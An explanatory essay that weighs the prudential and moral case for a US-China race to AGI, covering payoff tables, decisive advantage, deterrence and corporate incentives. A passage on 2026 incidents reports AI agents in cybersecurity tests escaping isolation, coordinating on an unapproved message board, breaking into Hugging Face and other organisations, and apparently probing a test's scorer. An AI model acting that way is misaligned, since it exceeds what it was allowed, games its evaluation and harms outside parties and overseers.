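# Is racing to develop AGI justified on prudential or on moral grounds?

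## What is a race to AGI, and what would justify one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in all cognitive domains, from mathematics and engineering to literature. A race to AGI is a contest in which governments or companies shape their AI policy around building it before their competitors, and give up some caution to do so. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. By September 2026, President Donald Trump was proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

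Defenders of racing appeal to national security or to the good of the world, and often to both. Trump makes the security appeal most clearly in his statement at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), where he calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. On the plan's website, the White House lists what victory would bring and names "the American people" as the beneficiaries. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a broader appeal in a July 2024 newspaper article, under a headline saying that a democratic vision for AI "must prevail over an authoritarian one".

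Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combines the prudential and moral appeals in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series he published in June 2024. He writes that superintelligence "is a matter of national security, and the United States must win", and later that the race will decide "whether freedom and democracy can survive for the next century and beyond". These claims need different support. An American can accept the security claim if she believes that Americans would be worse off if they lost the race. The claim about freedom and democracy concerns everyone, including the large majority of people who are neither American nor Chinese.

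### What counts as racing

Experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, the combined estimate of 2,778 experts was a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it is already here. They probably disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Rendall and colleagues, for example, require mastery of "most" cognitive tasks rather than all of them.

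Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in virtually all cognitive domains. It may follow AGI quickly, since AI that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up its own improvement. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) focuses on a race to superintelligence because a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if another state built it first, whereas superintelligence is the clearest case of an advantage that goes to whoever builds it first.

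That prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom required the lead to be enough for complete world domination. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical case against the race, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat any AI strong enough to confer such an advantage as a plausible target. The term "AGI race" is therefore slightly loose, since the race is to whatever system would confer the advantage.

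On one definition, an actor races to AGI if it acts in frontier AI mainly to speed up its own work and so reach AGI before anyone else. Such an actor gives priority to slowing its competitors and to avoiding rules and self-imposed limits that would slow its own development. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came close to stating both priorities in August 2026, when he stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

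A developer is racing if it puts speed ahead of caution when the two conflict. A laboratory that moves fast because its work is going well, but stops for six months when a test goes badly, is not racing. Attempts to hold a rival back are not always racing either. Two states that threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects are trying to slow AI down on both sides, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count that as deterrence.

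Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. They observed at the end of 2024 that the dominant view in American politics favoured such a lead over China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race needs a finishing line. Countries compete over economic output, but there is no GDP race, because no level of output ends the contest. In a contest over AI, a decisive strategic advantage would be the finishing line. Without one, the countries that fell behind could catch up later, or at least hold out together against the leader, so losing would be far less frightening.

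By this standard, it is unclear whether the American government is racing. The headings of its action plan cover topics from chip factories to AI in the courts. None mentions AGI, and several concern work to make AI safer and easier to evaluate. The government has also let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government intent on slowing its rival would be unlikely to do. Rendall and colleagues read this as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

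One can also argue for developing AGI quickly without favouring any side. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger lies in the long period of technological ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states are likely to misjudge one another. Getting through that period faster could make relations between them more stable. If she is right, both sides would benefit, but this benefit gives neither a reason to want to be first. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks haste is the problem because it drives developers to cut corners and makes accidents, misuse or war more likely.

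### Prudence and morality

Prudential reasons concern how an act affects the interests of the person who does it. Moral reasons concern what that person owes to others, or what would be good or bad for everyone. If a woman wakes with a fever on the morning of a job interview and can only get there on a crowded train, she has a prudential reason to go, because she wants the job. She also has a prudential reason to stay home, because she will probably interview badly. The risk of infecting other passengers gives her a moral reason to stay home, which would hold even if she were going to interview well. The same fact, in this case her fever, can supply both kinds of reason.

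*Against racing to AGI* distinguishes a self-interest view of racing from a moral one. On the self-interest view, a nation should race if racing serves that nation. On the moral view, given a cosmopolitan notion of morality, whether a nation should race depends on whether its victory would be much better for the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue at length only against the self-interest view, and say in one sentence that the same arguments undermine the moral view.

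One reconstruction of the case for racing rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not confers a decisive strategic advantage, that the nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or is likely to. A moral defence can keep most of these, but it must replace the assumption about the nation's security with the claim that the world would be much better off if that nation won. This claim is harder to support. A Chinese official could make the security argument as well as an American one, since losing might be terrible for either country, but the claim about the world can be true of at most one of them.

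The word "cosmopolitan" matters in that formulation. Impartial morality gives everyone's interests equal weight, whatever their nationality, but many people also believe in partial duties to particular people, such as those of parents to their children and governments to their citizens. A president who puts national security first may therefore be fulfilling a moral duty. But hardly anyone thinks that a duty to one's own citizens justifies imposing any risk, however large, on everyone else.

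Whether racing is prudent also depends on who is racing, which could be a nation, its current government, a company or the people who work there. Katzke and Futerman follow the defensive realist school of international relations in taking a nation's interest to be its survival and security. The government in office has other interests too, since it can take credit for a lead now and leave its successors to deal with any harm. Worse, as Katzke and Futerman point out, the few people in control of a superintelligence would hold a decisive advantage over their own country as well as over foreign ones, which would make a successful coup far more likely. Winning the race could therefore benefit a country's leader while harming its citizens.

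Companies have interests of their own. OpenAI has argued that certain rules on the use of copyrighted material would damage America's prospects against China. If such an argument succeeds, the company saves money whether or not the country becomes safer. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats, though they accept that some people who describe a race probably believe in it. Employees' salaries and shares may rise with the company's success, but they face the same chance of catastrophe as everyone else. An engineer who thinks the race is bad for her may still see no personal gain in quitting on her own.

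An act is morally forbidden if doing it would be wrong, required if not doing it would be wrong, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Every required act is therefore also permitted, though many permitted acts are optional. These distinctions determine how much each side has to prove. Someone who thinks racing serves the national interest already has a motive to race, and needs to show only that racing is permitted. Aschenbrenner's title makes a stronger claim, because "must" implies that racing is required. An opponent can refute that claim by showing that nobody is obliged to race, but racing could still be permitted. To establish that governments have a duty to observe a moratorium (an agreed or self-imposed halt to the development of superintelligence), she has to show that going ahead is forbidden.

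If "right" means at least permitted, prudence and morality can combine in four ways:

- Prudent and right: a democracy races with good reason to think it can do so safely, against a rival that really is bent on conquest, and intends to share the gains.
- Prudent but wrong: a state lowers its own risk of subjugation by building a system that endangers all of humanity.
- Imprudent but right: a state races to keep a tyranny from ruling the world, though this invites missile strikes on its own territory.
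- Imprudent and wrong: a state's haste frightens a rival that was not racing into joining in, and makes disaster likelier for both countries and for everyone else.

Katzke and Futerman give figures that fit the case where racing is prudent but wrong. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. The other 10% is the chance of loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer steer or stop advanced AI, which in this example threatens human survival. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence instead, ending in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that cares above all about its own survival considers both outcomes equally bad, so it builds the superintelligence because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk.

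The calculation comes out differently for humanity as a whole. It requires an assumption that Katzke and Futerman do not make, that the Chinese project would carry the same 10% chance of loss of control. If America holds back, the world faces a 2% chance of losing control and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. If America builds, the chance of losing control is 10%. Leaving aside what American dominance would mean for other countries, building is better for the world only if Chinese dominance would be more than about 44% as bad as a loss of control that could end humanity. Some people would accept that it is that bad, but the physicist Arthur Compton would not have. When discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he preferred slavery under the Nazis to "the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind".

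It is also doubtful whether the American choice in this example is prudent. Treating conquest as no better than extinction makes sense for a state as an institution, which ceases to exist either way, but most of its citizens would rather survive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, as part of an argument about self-interest, that extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's decisive strategic advantage.

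### Two dilemmas

The example also leaves out the rival's response to what the United States does, and much of the argument for racing depends on that response. A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a player best whatever the other player does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player's dominant strategy is to defect, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In a prisoner's dilemma over AGI, each state would most like to race while the other holds back. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back alone. Racing is better for each state whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because even a state that fully trusts its rival's promise gains by breaking its own.

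"Better" here means better for the state that is choosing. A government that gave equal weight to people in both countries would race against a restrained rival only if its own country stood to gain more than the other stood to lose. So if racing is a dominant strategy in a game of national interests, it is prudent, but it may still be morally unjustified.

A trust dilemma, or stag hunt, differs only in that each state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Neither state then has a dominant strategy, because each does best to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither state can do better by changing course alone, so two states can end up in a race that neither wanted.

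Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence has this structure, because even the winner would face the dangers of war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home. If so, verification may be enough to prevent a race, since inspectors who can show each side that the other is complying remove the reason to defect without changing the payoffs. The assurance need not be perfect, because a state has reason to race only once its confidence in the other's restraint falls below a critical level. That level drops as mutual restraint becomes more valuable relative to mutual racing.

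In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He gives two reasons: states have an incentive to race ahead to a decisive advantage, and they fear that others will act on that incentive. The fear drives a trust dilemma, and inspection could relieve it. But if the incentive is as strong as he thinks, so that a state would gain by racing even against a rival it knew was holding back, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need penalties heavy enough to outweigh the advantage. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs that much when survival is at stake.

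## What would the winner gain?

Whether two states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends largely on how much one of them could gain by racing alone. American officials now consider that gain very large. On 8 September 2026, Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". According to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, he also indicated that the large American defence budget would not protect the country if China pulled away.

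Five days later a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, and he suggested that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). The same day, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that China would "overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026).

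On 15 September Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI because losing the edge to China would have "serious national security implications for every American family". He also said that AI companies should slow down if they want to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). These remarks are hard to reconcile, because if every American family's security depends on the country's lead, a voluntary slowdown would endanger them as much as a compulsory one.

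### The case for being first

Short statements like these leave out how a lead in AI would improve national security. The full argument needs the four assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify, and is serious if all four are true.

The case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, since a government has little reason to take risks now for a technology that may be fifty years away. Company leaders have encouraged governments to expect it much earlier. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put human-level AI three to five years away. Both men run companies that benefit from such expectations, but some officials now share them. In testimony to Congress, Bessent cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a step toward AGI (Revell 2026, *Bessent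 says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

The next assumption is that a state will have a decisive strategic advantage if it controls AGI and its competitors do not. AGI could do most or all of the work that people now do, so the state could run huge numbers of copies to speed up its science, engineering and economic growth. It could then turn its wealth and technology into military power, including better weapons. In a paper on international security, OpenAI suggests that general models may change security more than specialised military models, because they could accelerate scientific discovery, improve planning in a long contest, and help leaders understand and anticipate events.

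In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead in superintelligence of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. Its technology was better but not unfathomable, and included guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

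A year or two matters so much to him because he expects an intelligence explosion, in which AGI would rapidly improve itself and could become superintelligence. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of the essays, he thinks this would take about a year, and that superintelligence would then accelerate every field of science and technology. A country that reached AGI a year late could therefore face a rival that already had superintelligence.

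The case also assumes that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets the advantage. Americans who favour racing mostly fear that an authoritarian state would use that advantage to abolish free elections and make totalitarian control permanent. But a winner with milder aims would still be a grave threat, because other countries would be safe only as long as it chose to leave them alone. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean science university KAIST, writes that companies may put profit first, but an American president has to consider national survival, and AI will shape productivity, military power and research all at once. He quotes a Korean saying, "The law is far away, but the fist is close," to explain why a president would see China as an immediate problem while the danger to humanity seems remote.

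Finally, someone else must be racing or likely to start, because a country without a competitor could take its time. American policy documents often assume this. The White House's July 2025 action plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that "the United States and its allies win this race". Analysts disagree about whether China is in fact racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the resulting view as a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other state races. Only the order of these numbers matters.

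Two further considerations make racing look less harmful. AGI might cure diseases and raise incomes, and a country would rather have those benefits early. Safety research may also depend on progress in frontier AI, since researchers need powerful systems to study and may eventually use AI to do some of the research. If so, slowing AI would also slow safety research. This is one way Trump could be right that winning would help with the risks, though he did not give this explanation himself.

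*U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists a Manhattan-style programme as its first recommendation. Aschenbrenner expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. According to the chapter summary posted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), "No startup can handle superintelligence."

The Commission also warns that China's near-monopoly on battery manufacturing has left American carmakers dependent on Chinese suppliers, and that Chinese storage systems could threaten the American power grid. Such dependence weakens a country's bargaining power, but the country can reduce it by building its own battery factories. The case for racing requires a loss that a country couldn't recover from in this way, so it rests mainly on the claim about decisive strategic advantage.

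### Is being first enough?

Suppose AI advances through numbered levels. Racing makes most sense if at some level, say 30, a country can dominate a rival at level 29. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be too continuous for such a threshold to exist. AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country at level 15 but give little advantage over one at level 29. If so, a country could build AGI first and still be unable to dominate anyone, because dominance would depend on the size of its lead.

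The Gulf War shows that a moderate technological lead can win battles against a weaker state, but it is poor evidence that a year's lead would let one nuclear power dominate another. Iraq was fighting with much older technology against armies that had already built their better weapons in large numbers. It had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition still stopped short of Baghdad.

In 2023, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argued from the history of general-purpose technologies (those that spread through the whole economy, as electricity did) that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that this is because military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other kinds of AI. An AI system might quickly design a better drone, but a country would still need factories,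 materials and time to build it in large numbers.

Nuclear weapons are a greater obstacle. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a technological lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader can overcome the strongest nuclear deterrent its rivals can build. Rendall and colleagues say some analysts think AI might do this by finding and destroying submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that other countries could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

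*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* shows how hard it would be to destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal in a first strike. If AI made such a strike 95% effective, a country with 600 warheads would still have 30, enough to do terrible damage to the attacker. Some states also have systems designed to retaliate even after an enemy has disabled their command networks. Few leaders would attack unless they were nearly certain of preventing retaliation, and AI cannot provide that certainty.

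Winter-Levy and Lalwani also point out that the United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, for ethical and political reasons among others. This is weaker evidence because it concerns what one country chose to do with an advantage, and advocates of racing fear a winner with fewer scruples.

Nobody can be confident about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues discuss a comparison between people trying to predict this and gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If the comparison is apt, it undermines both confident predictions that deterrence will survive and Aschenbrenner's confidence that a short lead would be enough to end it.

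### How long do leads last?

Even if a large lead would be decisive, a country would still have to gain and keep one. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner argued in 2025 that this is difficult because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. Each further advance takes the leader more of both, while the followers can learn from what it has already done.

One way to learn is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On the day of Bessent's warning, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of doing this. According to Bloomberg, the agencies said the companies had extracted "billions of tokens" (the small units of text that models process) from American models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. A week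 later, Bessent told a House committee that distillation was "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

His complaint weakens his own warning, because if Chinese companies can copy so much of what American companies achieve, being ahead does not keep a rival behind for long. Americans could copy a Chinese leader too, perhaps more easily, since anyone can download many of the best Chinese models. But a country that relies on distillation needs someone else to go first, and a leader that expected a decisive advantage could stop selling access to its best model.

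Theft would close the gap further, because whoever has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which level 5 would defeat a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 and could not reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a serious danger and calls for vastly better security. But thieves would still need chips and skilled engineers to run and improve a stolen model, and Bessent says that the United States has "a substantial lead" in advanced chips.

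A country that expects to lose may also resort to sabotage or fire missiles at a data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the leader in the race could not now reliably prevent such attacks by a powerful state, and that a successful one could stop work at the site almost immediately. They do not regard these points as conclusive, because AI might help companies defend themselves and a government might not dare to attack a nuclear-armed rival.

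The gap between the United States and China is currently small by at least one measure. Lee reports from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, and that the two countries had been trading the lead. JPMorgan judged that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) released in the summer, "landed close to the US capability frontier", although the United States still led. Qi (2026) quotes this assessment in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bloomberg also describes Chinese open-weight models as nearly as powerful as American ones and much cheaper to use.

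These figures don't measure military power, and they are a poor guide to how many months China is behind. The 2.7% gap dates from March, and companies have released newer models since. Tests of AI capability are also imprecise, and the United States has a larger lead in private investment and chips. Still, Chinese companies have come this close even though the United States has tried to deny them its most advanced technology, so a lead in models seems less likely to last.

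Lee draws a different lesson from the small gap, warning that the balance could quickly reverse if Washington slowed down while Beijing raced ahead. He may be right, but the small gap also makes a reversal less frightening, because if followers can catch up easily, America could regain the lead after losing it.

Because of these doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a state would still do better to race if its rival raced, and no worse if its rival held back. A cautious government that knew nothing about its rival's plans would therefore still race.

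The doubts should also raise the payoff for holding back alone, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave at 0. If a state that races alone is less likely to achieve dominance, the state that held back is less likely to end up dominated, so it should expect more than 0. If its expected payoff is higher than the payoff from a mutual race, neither side in the game still has a reason to race. Whether it is higher depends on how bad a mutual race would be, which is partly a question about safety.

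### What if AI speeds up AI research?

The possibility of an intelligence explosion is the best answer to the claim that leads are small and short-lived. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a small lead could grow rapidly once one group had automated AI research. Diminishing returns to computing power and data might not prevent this, because the automated researchers could keep finding more efficient algorithms, each of which would help them find the next.

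Suppose two projects are six months apart when the leader's AI starts to advance the field ten times faster than before. By the time the other project reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would previously have taken five years. Tenfold acceleration is a large assumption, but William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if developers keep scaling AI up without agreeing to slow down.

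The second project would then accelerate too, so the leader might have only a limited time to use its advantage. But it could use that time to interfere with its rival's AI development while building up its own economy, industry and eventually armed forces. It might also invent entirely new weapons. Theft would help the rival less, since stolen weights would soon be out of date.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that experts disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against the idea, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson have replied to him. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the use of AI coding agents to build AI. They also report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which would slow the leader's progress from better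 AI to more weapons. That delay would give rivals more time to respond.

Even if an intelligence explosion is likely, it may not give any country a decisive strategic advantage. A government gains that advantage only if it controls the AI, and very fast progress makes loss of control more likely.

This is a good reason to lower the expected prize, but probably not to dismiss it. Suppose that without an explosion the leader has a 10% chance of getting far enough ahead and, if it does, a 95% chance of keeping control. Its chance of a decisive advantage is then 9.5%. If an explosion raises the chance of getting far enough ahead to 60% but lowers the chance of keeping control to 70%, the chance of a decisive advantage rises to 42%. On these invented figures, the chance of keeping control would have to fall below about 16% before the explosion made a decisive advantage less likely. But a 30% chance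 of losing control would be a strong reason not to race, even if the explosion made winning more likely.

### What a company gains

A company can profit from being ahead without dominating anyone. If it releases the best model a few months before its competitors, it can win customers and persuade investors to pay for the next one. It can also attract researchers who want to work with the strongest systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that talent still moves between the leading laboratories, so a company that slows down may lose people to one that does not.

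An AI company can have a prudential reason to race even if its country has none, because the company's most dangerous competitor may be in the same city. If one American laboratory overtakes another, the United States is no weaker, but the laboratory that fell behind may lose its funding and close.

The company also bears only a small part of the risk. Suppose it has a 50% chance of going bankrupt if it slows down and a 20% chance if it races, but racing adds a 1% chance of global catastrophe. If it treats catastrophe as another way of going out of business, racing reduces its chance of failure from 50% to at most 21%. Everyone else faces an extra 1% chance of catastrophe, mostly without sharing in the profits. The calculation changes if the company's owners and staff give proper weight to their own lives.

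The commercial case also has weaknesses. Customers who can get a nearly equivalent open-weight model for a fraction of the price will pay less for the best one, so copying reduces the company's gain as well as the country's. Most customers also want a product that does their work reliably, which need not be AGI, and a serious accident could drive them away. A company therefore has a clearer commercial reason to stay close to the frontier than to be less cautious in order to reach AGI first.

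Companies may even gain if everyone slows down. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow its development of AI so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Each may believe that his company would do better if all of them slowed down than if all of them raced, but that stopping alone would ruin it. Others suspect a different motive. Lee points out that regulation can protect market leaders by raising barriers before latecomers catch up, and Bessent warned Congress against letting the large laboratories capture their regulators. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst whom Qi quotes, says that "no company will actually slow down."

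Ma offers no evidence for such a sweeping prediction, but a sincere company and a cynical one could both behave as he describes. Each would support rules that slowed its competitors and avoid a long pause that applied to it alone. A company's call for regulation is therefore weak evidence of whether it would make sacrifices for safety.

A company's speed in developing AGI does not show whether its country would benefit from winning the race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes what people are doing from what it is in their interests to do. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess does not make the event a chess tournament. Similarly, companies may be racing hard because a few months' lead is worth a great deal to them. A government that takes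 their haste as proof of a decisive national prize may be racing for a prize that does not exist.

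## How much danger makes racing a bad bet for the racer?

If a race ends in catastrophe, the racer suffers along with everyone else. Whether racing is prudent therefore depends on how much danger haste adds, how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing, and how much of the danger the racer would face anyway if its rival raced. Researchers have built formal models of this choice since 2016. Most imply that enough danger makes restraint rational, but one implies that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference.

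### How haste raises the risk

The simplest problem is lack of time. If racing doubles the pace of AI development, safety researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them, and half as long to use those systems as research assistants. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, researchers will have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level, including the dangerous ones.

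This answers part of the argument that slowing AI would also slow safety research. Researchers would wait longer for powerful systems to study, but they would have more time with each system built before AI becomes dangerous, and they need to learn enough by then. A racer could try to make up for the lost time by putting more people and AI systems to work on safety, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a developer in a close race will want to use them to advance further and fend off rivals instead.

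Racing also makes it harder to stop. In a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a developer is safe as long as its AI stays below the highest level of capability the developer can handle safely. Safety research raises that limit, ordinary AI research brings the developer closer to it, and tests show how close the developer is. If the next system would cross the limit, the developer needs the ability to hold back, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint. A developer that can't hold back, because a rival would overtake it, gains little from learning that its next system is dangerous.

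Much safety research loses its value in this way. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities and audits for hidden objectives help only a developer that can act on bad news. Researchers have also devised ways to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users, but most of them admit that these methods work only up to a certain level of capability. A developer that relies on these methods must be able to keep its systems below that level.

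Some dangers would remain even if the engineering went well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and they describe five. Misaligned AI, which does not act as its developers intend, could seize power. Someone could misuse AI that does obey. One state could attack another to stop it from reaching AGI. A series of smaller disruptions could weaken society until it collapsed. Finally, competition could lead people to hand AI more and more decisions until they no longer controlled their own institutions.

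Solving the alignment problem would remove only the first of these. The others call for laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take time, especially in democracies that debate their laws in public. A race leaves less time for this and gives developers a reason to keep their work secret from the public as well as their rivals.

Small risks can also add up. If each of the five had a 3% chance of happening (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. In reality, the risks are not fully independent. If AI turns out to be easy to align, for example, a takeover is less likely but misuse may be more likely. Still, winning the race would not make a country safe, because even after building controllable AGI first, it would have to get through several of these dangers.

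War is the hardest danger for a racer to avoid because it comes from the very advantage the racer is seeking. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to attack first, especially if the rival can't credibly promise not to use that advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue partly on this basis that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, because a state enters it to become more secure, but racing makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely. Their argument works best against people who are sure that superintelligence would be decisive, since greater certainty gives the losing state more reason to attack before the winner can use its advantage. Someone who doubts that AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent has less reason to fear such an attack, but also less reason to race.

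Even if AI never makes a disarming first strike reliable, a government that fears one could put its nuclear forces on higher alert and mistake ambiguous signs for an attack. Military AI could also leave commanders less time to decide or to use a hotline. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence from Rivera and colleagues (2024) that language models were worryingly prone to nuclear escalation. Those models are now old, and better ones might give calmer advice than a frightened general would.

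All this makes it likely that racing raises the racer's own risk, but nobody has measured by how much.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Several failures in 2026 are evidence of how well developers control their most capable systems. In July, OpenAI was running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) in a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

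The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

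Two leading developers failed to confine their agents, and at least one took a week to realise it. This weakens the case for racing, which assumes that the winner will control what it builds. Superintelligence would presumably be much harder to confine than these agents.

The incidents are weaker evidence about AI takeover. The agents were taking tests of their hacking skills, so breaking into computers was close to what their developers had asked for. METR thought the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, which is very different from seeking power. Humans could still shut the agents down. It also isn't clear that racing caused the failures, since even a careful developer can misconfigure a test.

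OpenAI's response is evidence about capability restraint. In August it announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. At that moment, at least, OpenAI was not racing. It could still stop without losing too much, but it might have decided differently if it had believed that a Chinese laboratory was a month away from a decisive advantage.

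### Can a lead pay for safety?

Aschenbrenner agrees that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and in Situational Awareness he treats this as a reason to get ahead. A country with a two-year lead could spend some months of it on safety at the most dangerous point and still finish first, while a two-month lead would leave no time for that.

This reply has some merit. A lead gives a developer what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, because the developer can stop without losing the race. It could even make sense to hurry through the levels where AI is harmless and slow down where it becomes dangerous, if developers could tell where the danger begins.

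But the country must first have a lead, and racing may leave it only slightly ahead if followers can copy or steal much of what it achieves, as they probably can now. Racing harder can also lead the rival to race harder, in which case both reach the dangerous levels sooner with the same gap between them. And saving months of lead for the end doesn't help legislatures and diplomats, who needed the years before that to act.

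The leader must also be willing to use up its lead by stopping just as AGI comes within reach, relying on its own estimate of how far behind a secretive rival is. That would be difficult for officials who had spent years warning that a short delay would be fatal. A government that wanted to keep this option open could decide in advance which test results would make it stop, and for how long, but to the extent that it followed such a plan, it would no longer be racing.

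### The payoff tables

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their arguments as a series of payoff tables. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that defenders of racing have in mind and change one outcome at a time. Each row below gives one state's payoffs, and the game is the same for its rival.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
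| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubts about dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After the case for cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

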